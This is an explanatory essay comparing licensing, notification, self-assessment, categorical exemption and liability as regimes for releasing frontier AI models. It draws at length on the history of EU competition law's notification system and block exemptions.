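# Moving from prior licensing to self-assessment in AI deployment regimes

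## Prior licensing, categorical exemption and self-assessment

An AI deployment regime is the set of rules that determines who decides whether a developer may release a model, and when. Each time a developer finishes training and testing a new model, someone must judge whether it is safe enough to put into use. The law can give that judgement to a public authority, the developer, or a court that considers the case only after someone has been harmed. The choice matters most for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time.

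In 2004 the European Union abolished a roughly forty-year-old procedure through which firms sought official approval for agreements that restrict competition, and left firms to judge for themselves whether their agreements were legal. Whether an AI regime should ever make a similar move depends partly on the effects of the EU's change and partly on how closely an AI model resembles a business agreement.

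### Five ways to decide on a release

Prior licensing makes an activity unlawful until an authority has approved that particular case. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for licensing frontier models in the United States, calls this "approval regulation", under which a firm may not market a product, or in some versions even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. US law already requires such approval for aircraft designs and medicines. Delays and mistaken refusals harm the developer and its customers, while mistaken approvals harm the public. In return, the developer gets a decision it can rely on.

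Notification with a waiting period also requires the developer to go to the authority first, but the release becomes lawful when the period ends unless the authority has objected. According to a history by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), drug applications under the 1938 drug statute took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency intervened. Amendments in 1962 required explicit approval instead. Licensing and notification may produce much the same results when the authority is well staffed. When it falls behind, the backlog delays harmless products under licensing, whereas under a waiting period it lets unexamined products through.

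A categorical exemption frees every case that meets stated conditions from individual approval. EU competition law calls it a block exemption. The European Commission's *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999), which proposed the later reform, describes rules that list the characteristics an agreement must have to qualify "without prior assessment". The rule-maker sets the conditions once for the whole class, and the firm judges only whether its own agreement meets them. If it does, the agreement is lawful without official review. If the conditions are too loose, the public bears the harm until the authority uses its power to withdraw the exemption from a particular case. A firm that misreads the conditions loses its protection and bears the consequences.

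Under self-assessment, the firm decides whether it meets the legal conditions and is responsible if it is wrong. The law presumes no answer in advance. A release is lawful or unlawful from its first day, depending on the facts, but an authority may not rule on it for years, if ever. Until then, the public bears any harm from a misjudgement. The burden of proof therefore matters a great deal. When the EU adopted self-assessment, the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) required whoever alleges an infringement to prove it, and required a firm that claims an exemption to prove that it meets the conditions. Such a firm has good reason to record its reasoning at the time. An AI law can require these records, so that an inspector has a dated file instead of an explanation written afterwards.

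Under liability alone, a developer can lawfully release a system without approval or a file. A court considers whether the developer took enough care only if an injured person sues. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) gives this timing as a reason for licensing, because a regime that applies only after harm has occurred may come too late when the possible harms are severe. Injured people bear the loss unless they win in court, and the developer risks a judgment whose size it could not foresee.

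Actual proposals, such as California's SB 1047, vetoed in September 2024, mix these forms. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the bill would have required frontier developers to submit safety plans and allowed the state's attorney general to seek damages where a failure to take reasonable care caused mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage.

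### An update to a deployed model

Suppose a developer has offered a model to the public for six months and now wants to replace it with a version trained further on programming problems. The new version writes better software and fixes a flaw that let users get around the old version's safety rules through prompting. It is also somewhat better at finding weaknesses in other people's code.

| Arrangement | What the developer does first | When the update may go out | If the update later proves dangerous |
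|---|---|---|---|
| Prior licensing | Applies for approval and submits test results | When the authority approves it | The authority revokes an approval that it gave itself |
| Notification with a waiting period | Files the same results | At the deadline, say after 60 days, if the authority has not objected | The authority must act against an update that it let pass |
| Categorical exemption | Checks that the update fits the exempt class, for instance updates that raise no score on listed hazard tests | At once, if it fits | The authority withdraws the exemption for this update |
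| Self-assessment with a duty to document | Tests the update, records why it meets the legal standard and keeps the file | As soon as the developer is satisfied | The authority calls for the file and may find that the release was unlawful from the start |
| Liability alone | Nothing that the law prescribes | At once | Injured people sue, and a court judges the developer's care |

Waiting for approval creates a safety risk in this example, because the faulty old version stays in use while the authority examines the repair. Releasing the update quickly is also risky, because under the last three arrangements the company can release the new ability to find software weaknesses to the public without anyone outside the company examining it first.

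Every arrangement except liability alone also needs a rule on whether an update counts as a new case. If the update inherits the legal status of the old version, the developer can ship it without applying, filing or writing anything. Many proposals identify the models they cover by the amount of computation used in training, and Ball and Ramakrishnan list difficulties with this approach. A regulator would have to decide whether to count computation spent on generating artificial training data, on failed runs, or on learning that continues after release. Training is also no longer the only source of a model's ability. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, performs better on many tasks when given more computing time to work on an answer, so a developer can make a model of that kind more capable by changing a setting.

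A rule can instead require a fresh check after any important change. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reports that Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI calls for verification before release and again after a major model update, though it binds only those who sell to the government. Someone still has to define "major", and the developer is the first to know that an update exists. Even a strict licensing regime therefore relies on the developer to judge, in borderline cases, whether it needs a licence.

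### Terms that are easy to confuse

A firm that assesses itself applies a binding standard that someone else wrote, whereas under voluntary self-regulation firms write the standard themselves and can drop it. Current AI policy often blurs this distinction. Schwab and colleagues examined 136 provisions on the evaluation of AI in jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Ninety provide for self-assessment, but only six of the 136 are in binding law, so at least 84 of the ninety are not. Firms may still follow guidance, and a Japanese interviewee in the study said that firms understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". But European firms after 2004 faced fines and unenforceable contracts if they judged wrongly, so their record is weak evidence of how AI developers would keep promises that carry no penalty.

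A duty to inform is likewise weaker than a duty to obtain consent. A developer that needs consent must wait for an answer, while one that only has to inform an authority may go ahead once it has sent its report. The authority can then use what it learns to open an investigation. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, required reporting for models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. *Certified Safe* noted in 2024 that no existing model had passed that threshold. Even reporting duties are less common than the debate suggests. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions that Schwab and colleagues found require anyone to share the results with a named authority.

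The word "notification" adds to the confusion because it can refer to either duty. In the EU competition procedure of 1962 to 2004, it meant an application. The law did not require firms to notify their agreements, but except for some listed types, the Commission could not grant an agreement an individual exemption unless the firm had notified it.

Licensing a firm and licensing a product are separate decisions, and aviation has a version of each. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that type certification approves the design of an aircraft and its parts, while production certification allows a manufacturer to build copies of an approved design. Copying a model takes almost no skill, so licensing an AI developer would have to depend on other things, such as its security and testing. In Smith's example of how several licences might fit together, Microsoft would hold one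 for the data centre, while OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to deploy it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan want the law to regulate large developers, identified for example by their yearly research spending, rather than individual models. They point to finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly and regulators supervise the company. Their argument leaves open whether those developers should need a licence. A licensed developer could ship the update described above without a new decision, as long as it kept to the terms of its licence. If the licence were for the model instead, it would have to be renewed or extended. A government could therefore stop approving individual models and still license the companies that make them.

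### Article 101 and its exemption

The European experience turns on one provision, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which is one of the European Union's two main treaties. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements between firms whose purpose or result is to prevent, limit or distort competition, if they may affect trade between member states. Price-fixing and market-sharing are among the examples it lists. The second paragraph makes a prohibited agreement automatically void, so that neither side can enforce it in court. The third allows an exemption for agreements that meet four conditions, all of which are necessary:

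1. The agreement helps to improve production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers receive a fair share of the benefit.
3. The agreement imposes no restriction that is not indispensable to those aims.
4. It does not allow the firms to eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products concerned.

Suppose two battery makers pool their research and promise not to develop the same technology with anyone else for five years. The promise may well restrict competition, but the agreement is still eligible for exemption if the joint work leads to better batteries, buyers gain from them, the research could not go ahead without the promise, and enough rival manufacturers remain. The text of the contract is not enough to judge whether these conditions are met. That requires evidence about the market and a forecast, and competent people can disagree about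 both.

The treaty does not specify who makes that assessment. According to the European Commission, the treaty's negotiators disagreed. Some delegations wanted agreements to be void until an authority approved them, while others wanted any agreement that met the conditions to be valid as soon as the firms concluded it. In national law, France had followed the second model since 1945, and Germany adopted the first for agreements between competitors in 1957. The negotiators agreed on the wording "may, however, be declared inapplicable" for the ban and left the choice of system to later legislation.

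The EEC Council's *Regulation No 17* (1962), the first law to put the article into practice, required approval and gave the Commission the sole power to grant it. This system lasted until 2004, long after the filings had exceeded the Commission's capacity to decide them. The Council of the European Union then replaced it with a regulation under which agreements that satisfy the four conditions are allowed, "no prior decision to that effect being required".

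Older documents cite the same provision as Article 85 (until 1999) or Article 81 (1999 to 2009). The substance of its three paragraphs did not change.

This history is a useful test because the Commission ran both systems under the same substantive conditions for exemption. Differences between the two periods can therefore provide evidence about approval and self-assessment as procedures.

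## How the EU notification system worked and why it was abandoned

Under Regulation 17, only the European Commission could grant exemptions from the ban on restrictive agreements. The ban itself applied without any official decision, and national courts and authorities could also enforce it. Except for a few listed types, an agreement that firms did not notify to the Commission was therefore void even if it met all four conditions for exemption.

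### From notification to decision

Suppose a Belgian and a Dutch glassmaker agreed on 1 January 1963 that one would make only bottles and the other only jars, each buying from the other what it no longer made. They sent the agreement to the Commission on 1 June. Under the rules that the EEC Council had adopted, the route to an exemption was as follows:

1. The Commission sent copies to the competition authorities of the member states, which could give their views.
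2. Its officials examined the agreement and its market. They could demand more information from the firms, and the Commission could fine a firm that gave false answers.
3. If the Commission intended to grant the exemption, it published a summary of the notification and gave outsiders at least a month to comment.
4. It put a draft decision to an advisory committee of national officials, with at least 14 days' notice of the meeting.
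5. It adopted and published the decision, which ran for a fixed period and could carry conditions.

The exemption could be backdated only to 1 June, so the contract was void for the five months before that. If the jar maker had failed to deliver in March, the bottle maker could not have enforced the contract in court, and the Commission could have fined both for carrying out an illegal agreement. Fines could reach a million units of account (the Community's bookkeeping currency) or 10% of a firm's turnover in the previous year, whichever was greater.

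From the day the Commission received a notification until the day of its decision, it could not impose these fines for anything the firms had described in the file. It could end this immunity early by telling the firms, after a preliminary examination, that the ban applied and an exemption was not justified. According to the Commission, it did so only in exceptional cases.

The system was therefore looser than the licensing of medicines, because the glassmakers could specialise without waiting for a decision. Until the decision came, they were safe from fines but could not be sure that a court would enforce their contract. Delay also put the public at risk, since a harmful agreement could operate for years, immune from fines, while it awaited a decision.

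### Why the Council chose approval

The European Commission proposed the regulation in October 1960 to inform the authorities, apply the article uniformly in six countries and give firms certainty. It later recalled that none of these aims was easy to achieve at the time.

The European Commission's officials knew little about the markets they were to supervise or the agreements that firms made in them, and victims of cartels seldom thought of complaining to the Commission. Firms could not get the exemption without notifying their agreements, which gave them a reason to supply the missing information themselves.

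Uniform interpretation was difficult because the six countries had little law in common. Italy and Luxembourg had no competition law. Belgium and the Netherlands penalised an illegal agreement only from the date on which an authority recorded the infringement. Courts in the six countries would probably have read the four conditions for exemption differently, and a lenient reading in one country could have done damage in the others. Azanda (2003), in *From Ex Ante to Ex Post Enforcement of Article 81*, explains that the founders feared private contracts would replace the trade barriers that governments were removing. Central control also had a precedent in the six countries' earlier treaty on coal and steel, which reserved the equivalent power to that community's executive.

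Certainty was a concern because a contract's validity depended on very general treaty wording that no court had yet interpreted. A firm could learn from an official decision whether its contract was valid.

In an opinion of 28 March 1961, the Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, workers and other interest groups, warned that the proposed notification system could overload the Commission with administrative work and leave it unable to examine agreements and their real effects in depth. The EEC Council adopted the system anyway, though it acknowledged in the preamble that the agreements were "probably very numerous" and that nobody could examine them all at the same time.

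### The backlog and the comfort letter

By 1967 the Commission had accumulated 37,450 cases, and its staff was small. In 1998, the only year for which it gave a count, it had 153 officials investigating competition cases of all kinds, including mergers, and the member states together had about 1,222. The Commission described these figures as merely indicative. With 153 officials in 1967, it would have had about 245 cases for each of them. Every formal exemption also had to go through publication, a committee and translation. The initial notice and the final decision both had to appear in all the Community's working languages, which grew from four in 1962 to eleven by 1999.

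To reduce the number of applications, the Commission published notices from 1970 explaining that agreements with only a negligible effect on competition or trade fell outside the ban. It also adopted block exemptions for common types of contract, which cut applications considerably. For the remaining applications, its officials developed a shortcut in the early 1970s called the comfort letter. A director in the competition department wrote to tell the firms that, on the information available, their agreement either did not fall under the ban or qualified for exemption. The letter generally required no published notice or committee meeting, and it reduced the translation work.

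By the late 1990s the European Commission was sending 150 to 200 comfort letters a year. It closed more than 90% of notifications informally, either by sending a comfort letter or by filing the case without further action. The filed cases included those where firms had withdrawn the notification or the agreement was no longer relevant. The Commission judged that the letters had worked very well and that firms generally accepted them.

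The Commission's comfort letters had two defects. Competitors and customers rarely had a chance to comment, because the Commission seldom published anything beforehand. The letters also did not bind national courts, as the European Court of Justice confirmed in 1980 in a case about the cosmetics firm Lancôme. A court could treat a letter only as one fact among others.

Suppose the two glassmakers had made their agreement in 1975 and received a letter stating that it qualified for exemption. In 1982 the jar maker wants to leave and argues before a Dutch court that the contract is void. The court may consider the letter, but it cannot grant the exemption itself. The bottle maker complied fully with the system and still cannot be sure of enforcing its contract. Notification was meant to give firms certainty, but the great majority of those that used it never received a binding decision.

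### Why serious cartels did not notify

Between 1988 and 1998, notifications made up 58% of the European Commission's new cases and complaints 29%. The Commission opened only the remaining 13% on its own initiative. On average, 6% of the cases it closed ended in a formal decision. The Commission concluded that the 1961 warning had been correct and that the flow of notifications had gradually reduced it to a reactive role.

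These percentages count cases, not working hours. An official can close a harmless notification with a letter, whereas a cartel investigation may occupy a team for years, so notifications may have taken less than 58% of the effort. Most of the own-initiative cases also began with information that someone had sent in informally. More staff time would have helped the Commission pursue such leads, but would not by itself have produced them. The Commission was also arguing for a reform when it published the figures. They show that notifications made up most of its intake, but it is harder to tell how much cartel enforcement the notifications displaced.

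Stronger evidence is that, in more than 35 years of reviewing notified agreements, the Commission issued only nine decisions prohibiting one that nobody had complained about.

The incentives to notify explain much of this. A firm with a reasonable chance of an exemption gained from notifying, because it received immediate immunity from fines and perhaps an enforceable contract later. Firms that secretly fixed prices had no such chance, and they had little use for an enforceable contract because they were unlikely to sue each other over it in public. Notifying would also have given the evidence to the Commission, which would have passed copies to the national authorities and could have withdrawn the firms' immunity after a preliminary examination. It was rational for these firms to stay silent, so the Commission received large numbers of the agreements least likely to be harmful and almost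 none of the most harmful ones.

The count of nine prohibitions understates what notification achieved, because it excludes cases in which someone had also complained and agreements that firms rewrote or dropped to win approval. For older agreements, the regulation expressly allowed the Commission to limit the period for which the ban applied if the firms amended them. Some firms may also have drafted more cautiously because they knew an official would read the text, but none of these effects could have exposed a secret cartel.

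Azanda mentions a different defence, that no notification system could detect hard-core cartels and that this one was meant to gather information and clear agreements in the grey area between plainly legal and plainly illegal. On that view, nine prohibitions are about what one should expect. The defence is plausible for the 1960s, when the Commission still had to learn how markets worked. It is weaker for the 1990s, when the procedure took up staff whom the Commission wanted for cartel investigations.

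### Notification as a way to stop national proceedings

Firms learned to exploit the Commission's sole power to grant exemptions to delay lawsuits. Suppose a shop sues a manufacturer in a national court because the manufacturer's agreement with its dealers shuts the shop out. The court can apply the ban, but it cannot decide whether the agreement deserves an exemption. The manufacturer can therefore claim that it does, notify the agreement to the Commission, perhaps years after signing it, and ask the court to wait for the answer. An exemption could not cover the period before the notification, but the manufacturer gains time while the shop remains shut out.

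In *Delimitis*, a 1991 judgment on a German beer-supply contract, the Court of Justice held that a national court could still apply the ban itself if the agreement clearly could not be exempted. The tactic therefore worked only for agreements with an arguable case for exemption, but those were the ones that firms notified anyway. National competition authorities were in a weaker position than the courts, since they lost jurisdiction automatically as soon as the Commission opened its own procedure.

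In 1997 the European Commission announced that it felt justified in giving low priority to notifications whose main purpose was to suspend national proceedings. This saved its staff some work, but courts that had already decided to wait for the Commission's decision had to wait longer. The Commission called firms' use of notifications to block national cases a major obstacle to enforcement by national courts. It gave no count of the cases blocked this way, so how often this happened is unknown.

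Since the 1980s the Commission had been urging national courts and authorities to take over more of the work. It published notices on cooperation with the courts in 1993 and with the authorities in 1997. Victims remained reluctant to use either route, with good reason, because only the Commission could grant an exemption.

### The repairs that the Commission rejected

By 1999 the Community had grown from six members and 170 million people to fifteen members and 380 million, and it expected to have more than twenty members soon. The European Commission considered several ways to keep and improve the approval system, and judged them against three aims: freeing its staff to pursue serious cartels, letting national bodies apply the whole article, and giving firms enough certainty at a lower cost.

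One proposal was to share the power to exempt agreements with national authorities. In October 1998, the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, described a version in which each case would go to the authority of the country where the agreement had its centre of gravity. The Commission would keep cases that mattered to the Community as a whole, for instance because they raised new legal questions. Another version would have divided cases by the firms' turnover, as EU merger control does. The Commission objected that both would spread the notifications over more offices without reducing their number. A national decision was valid only in the country that issued it, so it could not settle an agreement covering several countries. National courts would also still have had to wait for an authority to decide. Under turnover thresholds, firms might look for the most lenient law if national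 authorities applied their own, and if the authorities applied Community law, firms might have to notify several of them and receive conflicting answers. Every country would also have needed a notification system, including future members whose administrations might not have been able to run one.

Simplifying the procedure seemed a more modest option. The Commission could have dropped some translations and consulted the advisory committee less formally. This would have sped up each decision without reducing the number of files. The number might well have grown, because a quick, binding decision is more useful to a firm than a comfort letter, and more firms would have applied for one.

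Approval by silence already existed on a small scale. Under several block exemption regulations, a firm could notify the European Commission of an agreement containing restrictions that the regulation neither allowed nor forbade, and the agreement was exempt if the Commission did not object within six months. Some people proposed the same rule for all agreements. The Commission replied that this would give firms a powerful incentive to notify every agreement, that preparing a notification would cost them as much as before, and that it lacked the staff to handle large numbers of files. With so few staff, many agreements would have become exempt without being examined.

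Other proposals would have relaxed the requirement to notify. The regulation already excused certain agreements from notification, mostly those that mainly affected a single country, and the Commission could exempt these from the day they were signed. Extending that list would have solved the problem of the glassmakers' first five months. The Commission accepted that firms would gain certainty and that supervision would not suffer. It rejected the idea because it alone, and not national courts or authorities, would still have been able to grant exemptions.

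A more radical suggestion was to weigh an agreement's benefits when deciding whether it restricted competition in the first place, which American lawyers call a rule of reason. A beneficial agreement would then have needed no exemption, and so no notification. The Commission thought this would have left the treaty's exemption paragraph without a purpose, and that only a treaty amendment could do that. The reform would also have depended on which cases came up and whether the courts agreed, and could have taken many years.

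The Commission judged each repair separately, but some might have worked better together. For example, sharing the power to exempt would have met its main objection to a longer list of agreements free from notification. It also did not consider a larger staff as a separate option, beyond remarking that the approval system would require "enormous resources" and impose heavy costs on firms. Its strongest argument against approval is therefore the one that applied to most of the repairs. Firms would keep notifying as long as they gained something by it, and faster or more attractive decisions would bring in more notifications.

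It instead proposed the self-assessment system that the Council later adopted, in which national authorities and courts would apply the whole article alongside the Commission. It would have kept prior approval only for production joint ventures that required large investments.

### The defence of the old system and the critics of its replacement

The European Commission believed that central approval had been the only appropriate choice for the early years, because it created a "culture of competition" in countries that had barely known one. Individual decisions, and the Court of Justice judgments that upheld or annulled them, gradually settled what the four conditions meant. The Commission then used this experience to write general rules. It argued that by 1999 firms and their lawyers knew the law well enough to apply it themselves, which they could not have done in 1962.

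This argument suggests that a period of licensing can produce the knowledge that later makes licensing unnecessary, which matters for any regime that starts with approval. The record supports it only in part. Precedents came from reasoned, published decisions, which ended a small minority of cases. Other firms learned little from a comfort letter beyond the one that received it. Much of the learning therefore came from a few of the thousands of files. National courts might also have developed the same principles if the Council had let them apply the exemption from the start. Azanda notes that calls for this began soon after 1962. The history cannot show how well it would have worked, because the six countries never tried it together.

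Critics of the reform doubted that the learning was complete. Opposition came mainly from German and British observers, while most governments were cautiously positive. The German law professor Wernhard Möschel titled his reply to the White Paper *Europäische Wettbewerbspolitik auf Abwegen* ("European competition policy gone astray") (Möschel, 1999).

Goldschmidt and Lanz (2001), in *Maybe Definitely*, tested the claim that the law was clear, using the Commission's formal proposal of 2000. One of their examples is the notice on minor agreements, which firms could not safely rely on. Until 1997 it said that firms with a market share below 5% could normally consider themselves safe. Yet in 1983 the Court of Justice found that a share of 3.18% was enough for the ban to apply, and in three cases in the 1980s the Commission itself applied the ban to firms with shares of 2, 3 and 4%.

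They also doubted that the courts would resolve such uncertainties quickly. National courts can ask the Court of Justice how to interpret European law, but a case usually takes years to reach it, and the answer is often specific to the dispute. The need for such answers had not declined as the law matured. The number of rulings on competition questions referred by national courts rose from about one a year in the 1960s to six in the 1980s and more than a dozen by the mid-1990s, although the Community had also gained members.

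Under the old system, a firm in doubt could notify, receive some guidance and lower its risk of a fine. Goldschmidt and Lanz argued that the new system would leave it carrying the whole risk, with no simple way to ask. Firms did lose something valuable, particularly the immunity, which they had received even if the Commission never answered. But the examples Goldschmidt and Lanz gave also weaken their case for keeping the old system for the time being. The contradictions over market shares had arisen and persisted during nearly four decades of notification, so there was no assurance that more years of it would remove them.

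Azanda, writing after the Council had adopted the reform, also criticized it but was less attached to notification. Firms had found it expensive to gather the required information, and some had drawn the Commission's attention to agreements it might otherwise have left alone. Azanda argued that the new system would not deliver what the Commission had promised, but suggested improving it rather than returning to the old one.

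Political scientists and lawyers have also asked why the Commission would volunteer to give up a monopoly. Whish (2006), in *Review of O´Donoghue and Padilla*, described it as having been prepared to think the unthinkable. Lehmkuhl, in *On Government, Governance and Judicial Review*, asked why an agent would hand powers back to the member states that had delegated them, and found part of the answer in the Commission's own strategy. According to Kassim and Wright (2007), in *Revisiting Modernisation*, the dominant view among scholars was that the Commission had used the language of decentralisation to extend its influence over national authorities, but their own research led them to dispute this. If the dominant view is right, the Commission may have exaggerated the burden of notification in the White Paper to justify a change it wanted for other reasons. The main facts do not depend on its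 motives, though. The backlog of 1967 arose three decades before the reform, and the Court of Justice had settled the weak legal status of comfort letters by 1980.

Goldschmidt and Lanz accepted that the system needed reform but objected to the timing. They wanted the legislator to end notification only after adopting clear and preferably binding rules that firms could rely on. They saw a promising start in a 1999 regulation that exempted most agreements between suppliers and distributors with a market share of up to 30%. Unlike the notice on minor agreements, the regulation bound every court and authority in the Union.

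## Categorical exemptions in competition law

The 1999 regulation that Goldschmidt and Lanz welcomed was one of a series of block exemptions. The series began in 1967, when the Commission exempted exclusive dealing contracts, such as those under which a manufacturer supplies only one dealer in an area. General self-assessment followed in 2004.

The European Commission had few precedents for its first block exemption, in 1967, because it had adopted its first formal decision under Article 101 only in June 1964, but it had tens of thousands of notified contracts on file. Many of them must have been much alike, because the exemption removed almost three-quarters of the pending cases, according to *Block Exemption Regulations and Public Policy* (Brook, 2022). Notifications also came before exemptions in other fields. About 400 notified agreements on car sales were pending in the mid-1980s when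 the Commission adopted an exemption for them. By April 1999, it had eight such regulations in force, covering exclusive distribution, exclusive purchasing, car sales and servicing, franchising, technology licences, specialisation, joint research and insurance. An authority that has seen many agreements can therefore write a useful category before it has formally decided many cases.

### The parts of a block exemption

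A block exemption starts with an enabling law. The treaty lets the Council make detailed rules for applying the four conditions. The Council delegated part of this power to the Commission for distribution and licensing contracts in 1965, for standards, joint research and specialisation in 1971, and for insurance in 1991. The enabling law also limits what the Commission may exempt. Kinsella (2022), in *Are there any restraints on vertical block exemptions*, argued that the Commission's approach to its latest revision overlooked such limits and risked creating considerable legal uncertainty.

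The main exemption now in force, the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/720* (2022), covers vertical agreements. These are made between firms at different levels of the production or distribution chain, such as a manufacturer and a shop, and set the terms on which they buy, sell or resell goods or services. The European Commission's *Guidelines on vertical restraints* (2022) explain why these agreements are generally less harmful than agreements between competitors. A manufacturer loses sales if its dealers charge too much or serve customers badly, so it usually wants low prices and good service from them. It has no such interest in a rival manufacturer's low prices.

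The regulation exempts an agreement only if neither the supplier's share of the market on which it sells nor the buyer's share of the market on which it purchases exceeds 30%. Up to that limit, the Commission presumes that vertical agreements generally improve production or distribution and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, unless they contain certain severe restrictions. The regulation also lists two kinds of restriction that it does not exempt. A "hardcore" restriction, such as a minimum resale price, removes the exemption from the whole agreement. If the restriction is only "excluded", such as a promise of more than five years not to sell competing goods, the rest of the agreement remains exempt as long as it can be separated from the restriction.

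The Commission or a national authority can withdraw the exemption from an agreement that turns out to be harmful. Where similar restrictions cover more than half of a market, the Commission can also remove the exemption for that kind of restriction throughout the market. The regulation expires on 31 May 2034.

These parts work together because the Commission needs only "sufficient certainty" about the category as a whole, not certainty that every agreement in it is harmless. It can withdraw the exemption from individual agreements that prove harmful.

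### From permitted clauses to a market-share ceiling

The early block exemptions, by contrast, each contained a "white" list of clauses that a contract could include and a "black" list of clauses that disqualified it from the exemption. From the mid-1980s, some also had a "grey" area for clauses on neither list, which firms could submit under the six-month objection procedure. An agreement could lose its protection because of a trivial or technical detail in one clause.

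Brook describes checking a contract against these lists as pigeon-holing. The check was quick, and most of the early exemptions did not depend on the firms' market power, so they did not require anyone to define a market or estimate a market share. A firm's lawyer could do most of the check by comparing the contract with the regulation.

The disadvantage was that firms copied the white list. The Council had partly intended this, having written in its enabling regulations that it was desirable for firms to modify their agreements to fit an exemption. Firms whose contracts did not fit usually rewrote them. After the exemption for car sales appeared, firms changed most of the roughly 400 pending agreements to match it. The Commission noted in its annual report for 1980 that it had just refused an individual exemption to an agreement that neither fitted a block exemption nor had been amended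 voluntarily, the first such refusal since 1967.

Brook traces the criticism of this practice to a 1985 resolution of the European Parliament, which complained that the Commission used block exemptions as a shortcut because it had too few staff. The competition lawyers Valentine Korah and Barry Hawk later argued that the exemptions acted as a straitjacket. They gave a firm with an efficient but unusual contract good reason to replace it with a standard one, even if the change benefited neither the firm nor its customers.

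By the late 1990s the Commission had accepted the criticism. Its 1999 regulation on vertical agreements replaced several narrower exemptions, dropped the white list and the objection procedure, and introduced the 30% market-share ceiling. Firms within that ceiling have since been able to use any clause that the Commission has not listed as prohibited, whereas the old exemptions covered only the clauses it had listed in advance.

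This gave firms more freedom but made it harder for some to know whether they were covered. A small manufacturer can usually tell that its share is far below the 30% ceiling, but one near the ceiling needs an economic study, and the answer may depend on how an authority defines the market. If espresso machines are a separate market, a manufacturer may have 35% of it, while the same sales may be 12% of the market for all coffee makers. The old lists were worse at separating harmful contracts from harmless ones, but firms could apply them without defining a market.

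### A distribution agreement under the current regulation

Suppose an espresso machine manufacturer with 25% of its market signs a contract with a chain of kitchen shops that buys 5% of the machines sold to retailers. The chain promises to buy all its espresso machines from the manufacturer for four years.

The firms first confirm that both their market shares are below 30%, then check the two lists. A promise to buy more than 80% of one's needs from a single supplier counts as a promise not to sell competing goods, but the regulation allows this for up to five years. The contract contains nothing else on either list, so it is exempt. The firms do not have to show that coffee drinkers benefit from it. To withdraw the exemption, an authority would have to prove that the contract restricts competition and fails at least one of the four conditions.

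Now suppose the manufacturer has 35% of the market and everything else is the same. The contract loses the safe harbour, but under the express terms of the regulation it is not presumed illegal. The first question is whether it restricts competition at all. It may not if rival manufacturers can easily reach customers through other shops, and then it needs no exemption. If it does restrict competition, it is still lawful if it meets the four conditions. The manufacturer might show that it trains the chain's staff to repair the machines, that customers get better service as a result, that it could not recover the cost of the training without four years of exclusive sales, and that its rivals still have plenty of outlets.

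The two cases differ mainly in who bears the burden of proof. At 25%, the authority must show that the contract fails one of the four conditions. At 35%, the authority must still prove that the contract restricts competition, but the firms must then prove that it meets all four. If they cannot, the exclusivity promise is void, even if both firms believed it was lawful.

In the third version, the manufacturer's market share is back at 25%, but the contract forbids the chain to sell a machine for less than €400. This is a hardcore restriction, so the whole contract loses the exemption, including the four-year promise, which would otherwise be exempt. The manufacturer could instead recommend a price of €400 or set it as a maximum, as long as it didn't use pressure or incentives to make it a fixed or minimum price.

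Even the third contract can in principle qualify under the four conditions, because under the guidelines it gets the same individual assessment as the contract at 35%. Its chances are much poorer, though, because the regulation treats minimum resale prices as a severe restriction and the firms would have to show that customers benefit from a clause that stops shops from charging them less. Removing the clause would be easier and would restore the exemption.

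### Thresholds that miss the danger

Market share is only a proxy for the ability to harm competition. It works poorly for joint research, where the firms may be competing to develop a product that nobody sells yet. Two companies can have a market share of zero and still be the only ones close to success. To address this, the Commission's 2022 draft of a new research exemption would have denied the exemption where fewer than three comparable research efforts remained in competition with the firms' own, according to Mondaq's *New EC draft HBERs and UK draft horizontal guidelines shape horizontal agreements*. This test would have measured the danger more directly, but it would have been harder to apply because a firm knows its own sales much better than its rivals' unpublished research.

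A market-share ceiling for each firm can also miss harm that several firms cause together. If four manufacturers each have 25% of a market and each ties its shops to a single brand, every contract passes the test, but a fifth manufacturer may find no shop that will stock its machines. Under the regulation, such parallel networks are a particularly important ground for withdrawing the exemption. Withdrawal helps only after someone has noticed the pattern, and a firm cannot see it by assessing its own contract.

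A firm's market share can also pass the exemption's limit after it signs a contract. If a manufacturer's share first rises above 30% in 2026, its contracts remain exempt until the end of 2028. This gives it time to renegotiate and prevents one good year from putting the legal status of its contracts in doubt. The two years apply however far the share rises, so a firm that jumps from 29% to 60% gets as long as one that reaches 31%. The rule suits markets where shares change slowly, but in faster-moving ones the authority would have to rely on withdrawing the exemption while the firm's power was growing fastest.

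### Categories that age

Commerce can also change while the text of an exemption stays the same. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Vertical Block Exemption Regulation* (2020) acknowledges that the 2010 vertical exemption largely continued the 1999 text. Online sales and platforms grew rapidly after its adoption. The evaluation found that several parts of the exemption were no longer working well, mainly because of these changes, according to a summary by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *EU Commission publishes findings on VBER evaluation* (2020).

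Because the exemption had an expiry date, the Commission had to let it lapse, renew it or revise it. The Commission began its review in October 2018, and the new text took effect in June 2022. It treats online platforms as suppliers and does not exempt a platform's agreements with sellers if the platform competes with them in selling the same goods. It also excludes clauses that stop sellers from offering consumers better terms on rival platforms. Contracts that had qualified under the old rules stayed exempt for another year.

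The review worked, but slowly. Like its predecessor, the 2022 regulation lasts twelve years, which would be very long for an exemption covering AI models. A shorter term would limit the damage from an outdated category, but firms would have to check their contracts more often, and officials would have less experience with each version before writing the next.

An expiry date also does not guarantee a critical review. The European Commission twice extended a 2009 exemption for groups of shipping lines that run joint services, although critics said it had no basis in economic theory. The Commission eventually let it expire because it no longer promoted competition in the sector. The insurance exemption also lapsed, in 2017. Brook defends block exemptions as open political compromises among governments, EU institutions and industry, and argues that they attract more scrutiny than a decision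 by officials not to pursue a case. That is a good reason to put such compromises in a public regulation. But the same industries take part in the negotiations over renewal, and they have more to lose from expiry than the public has to gain.

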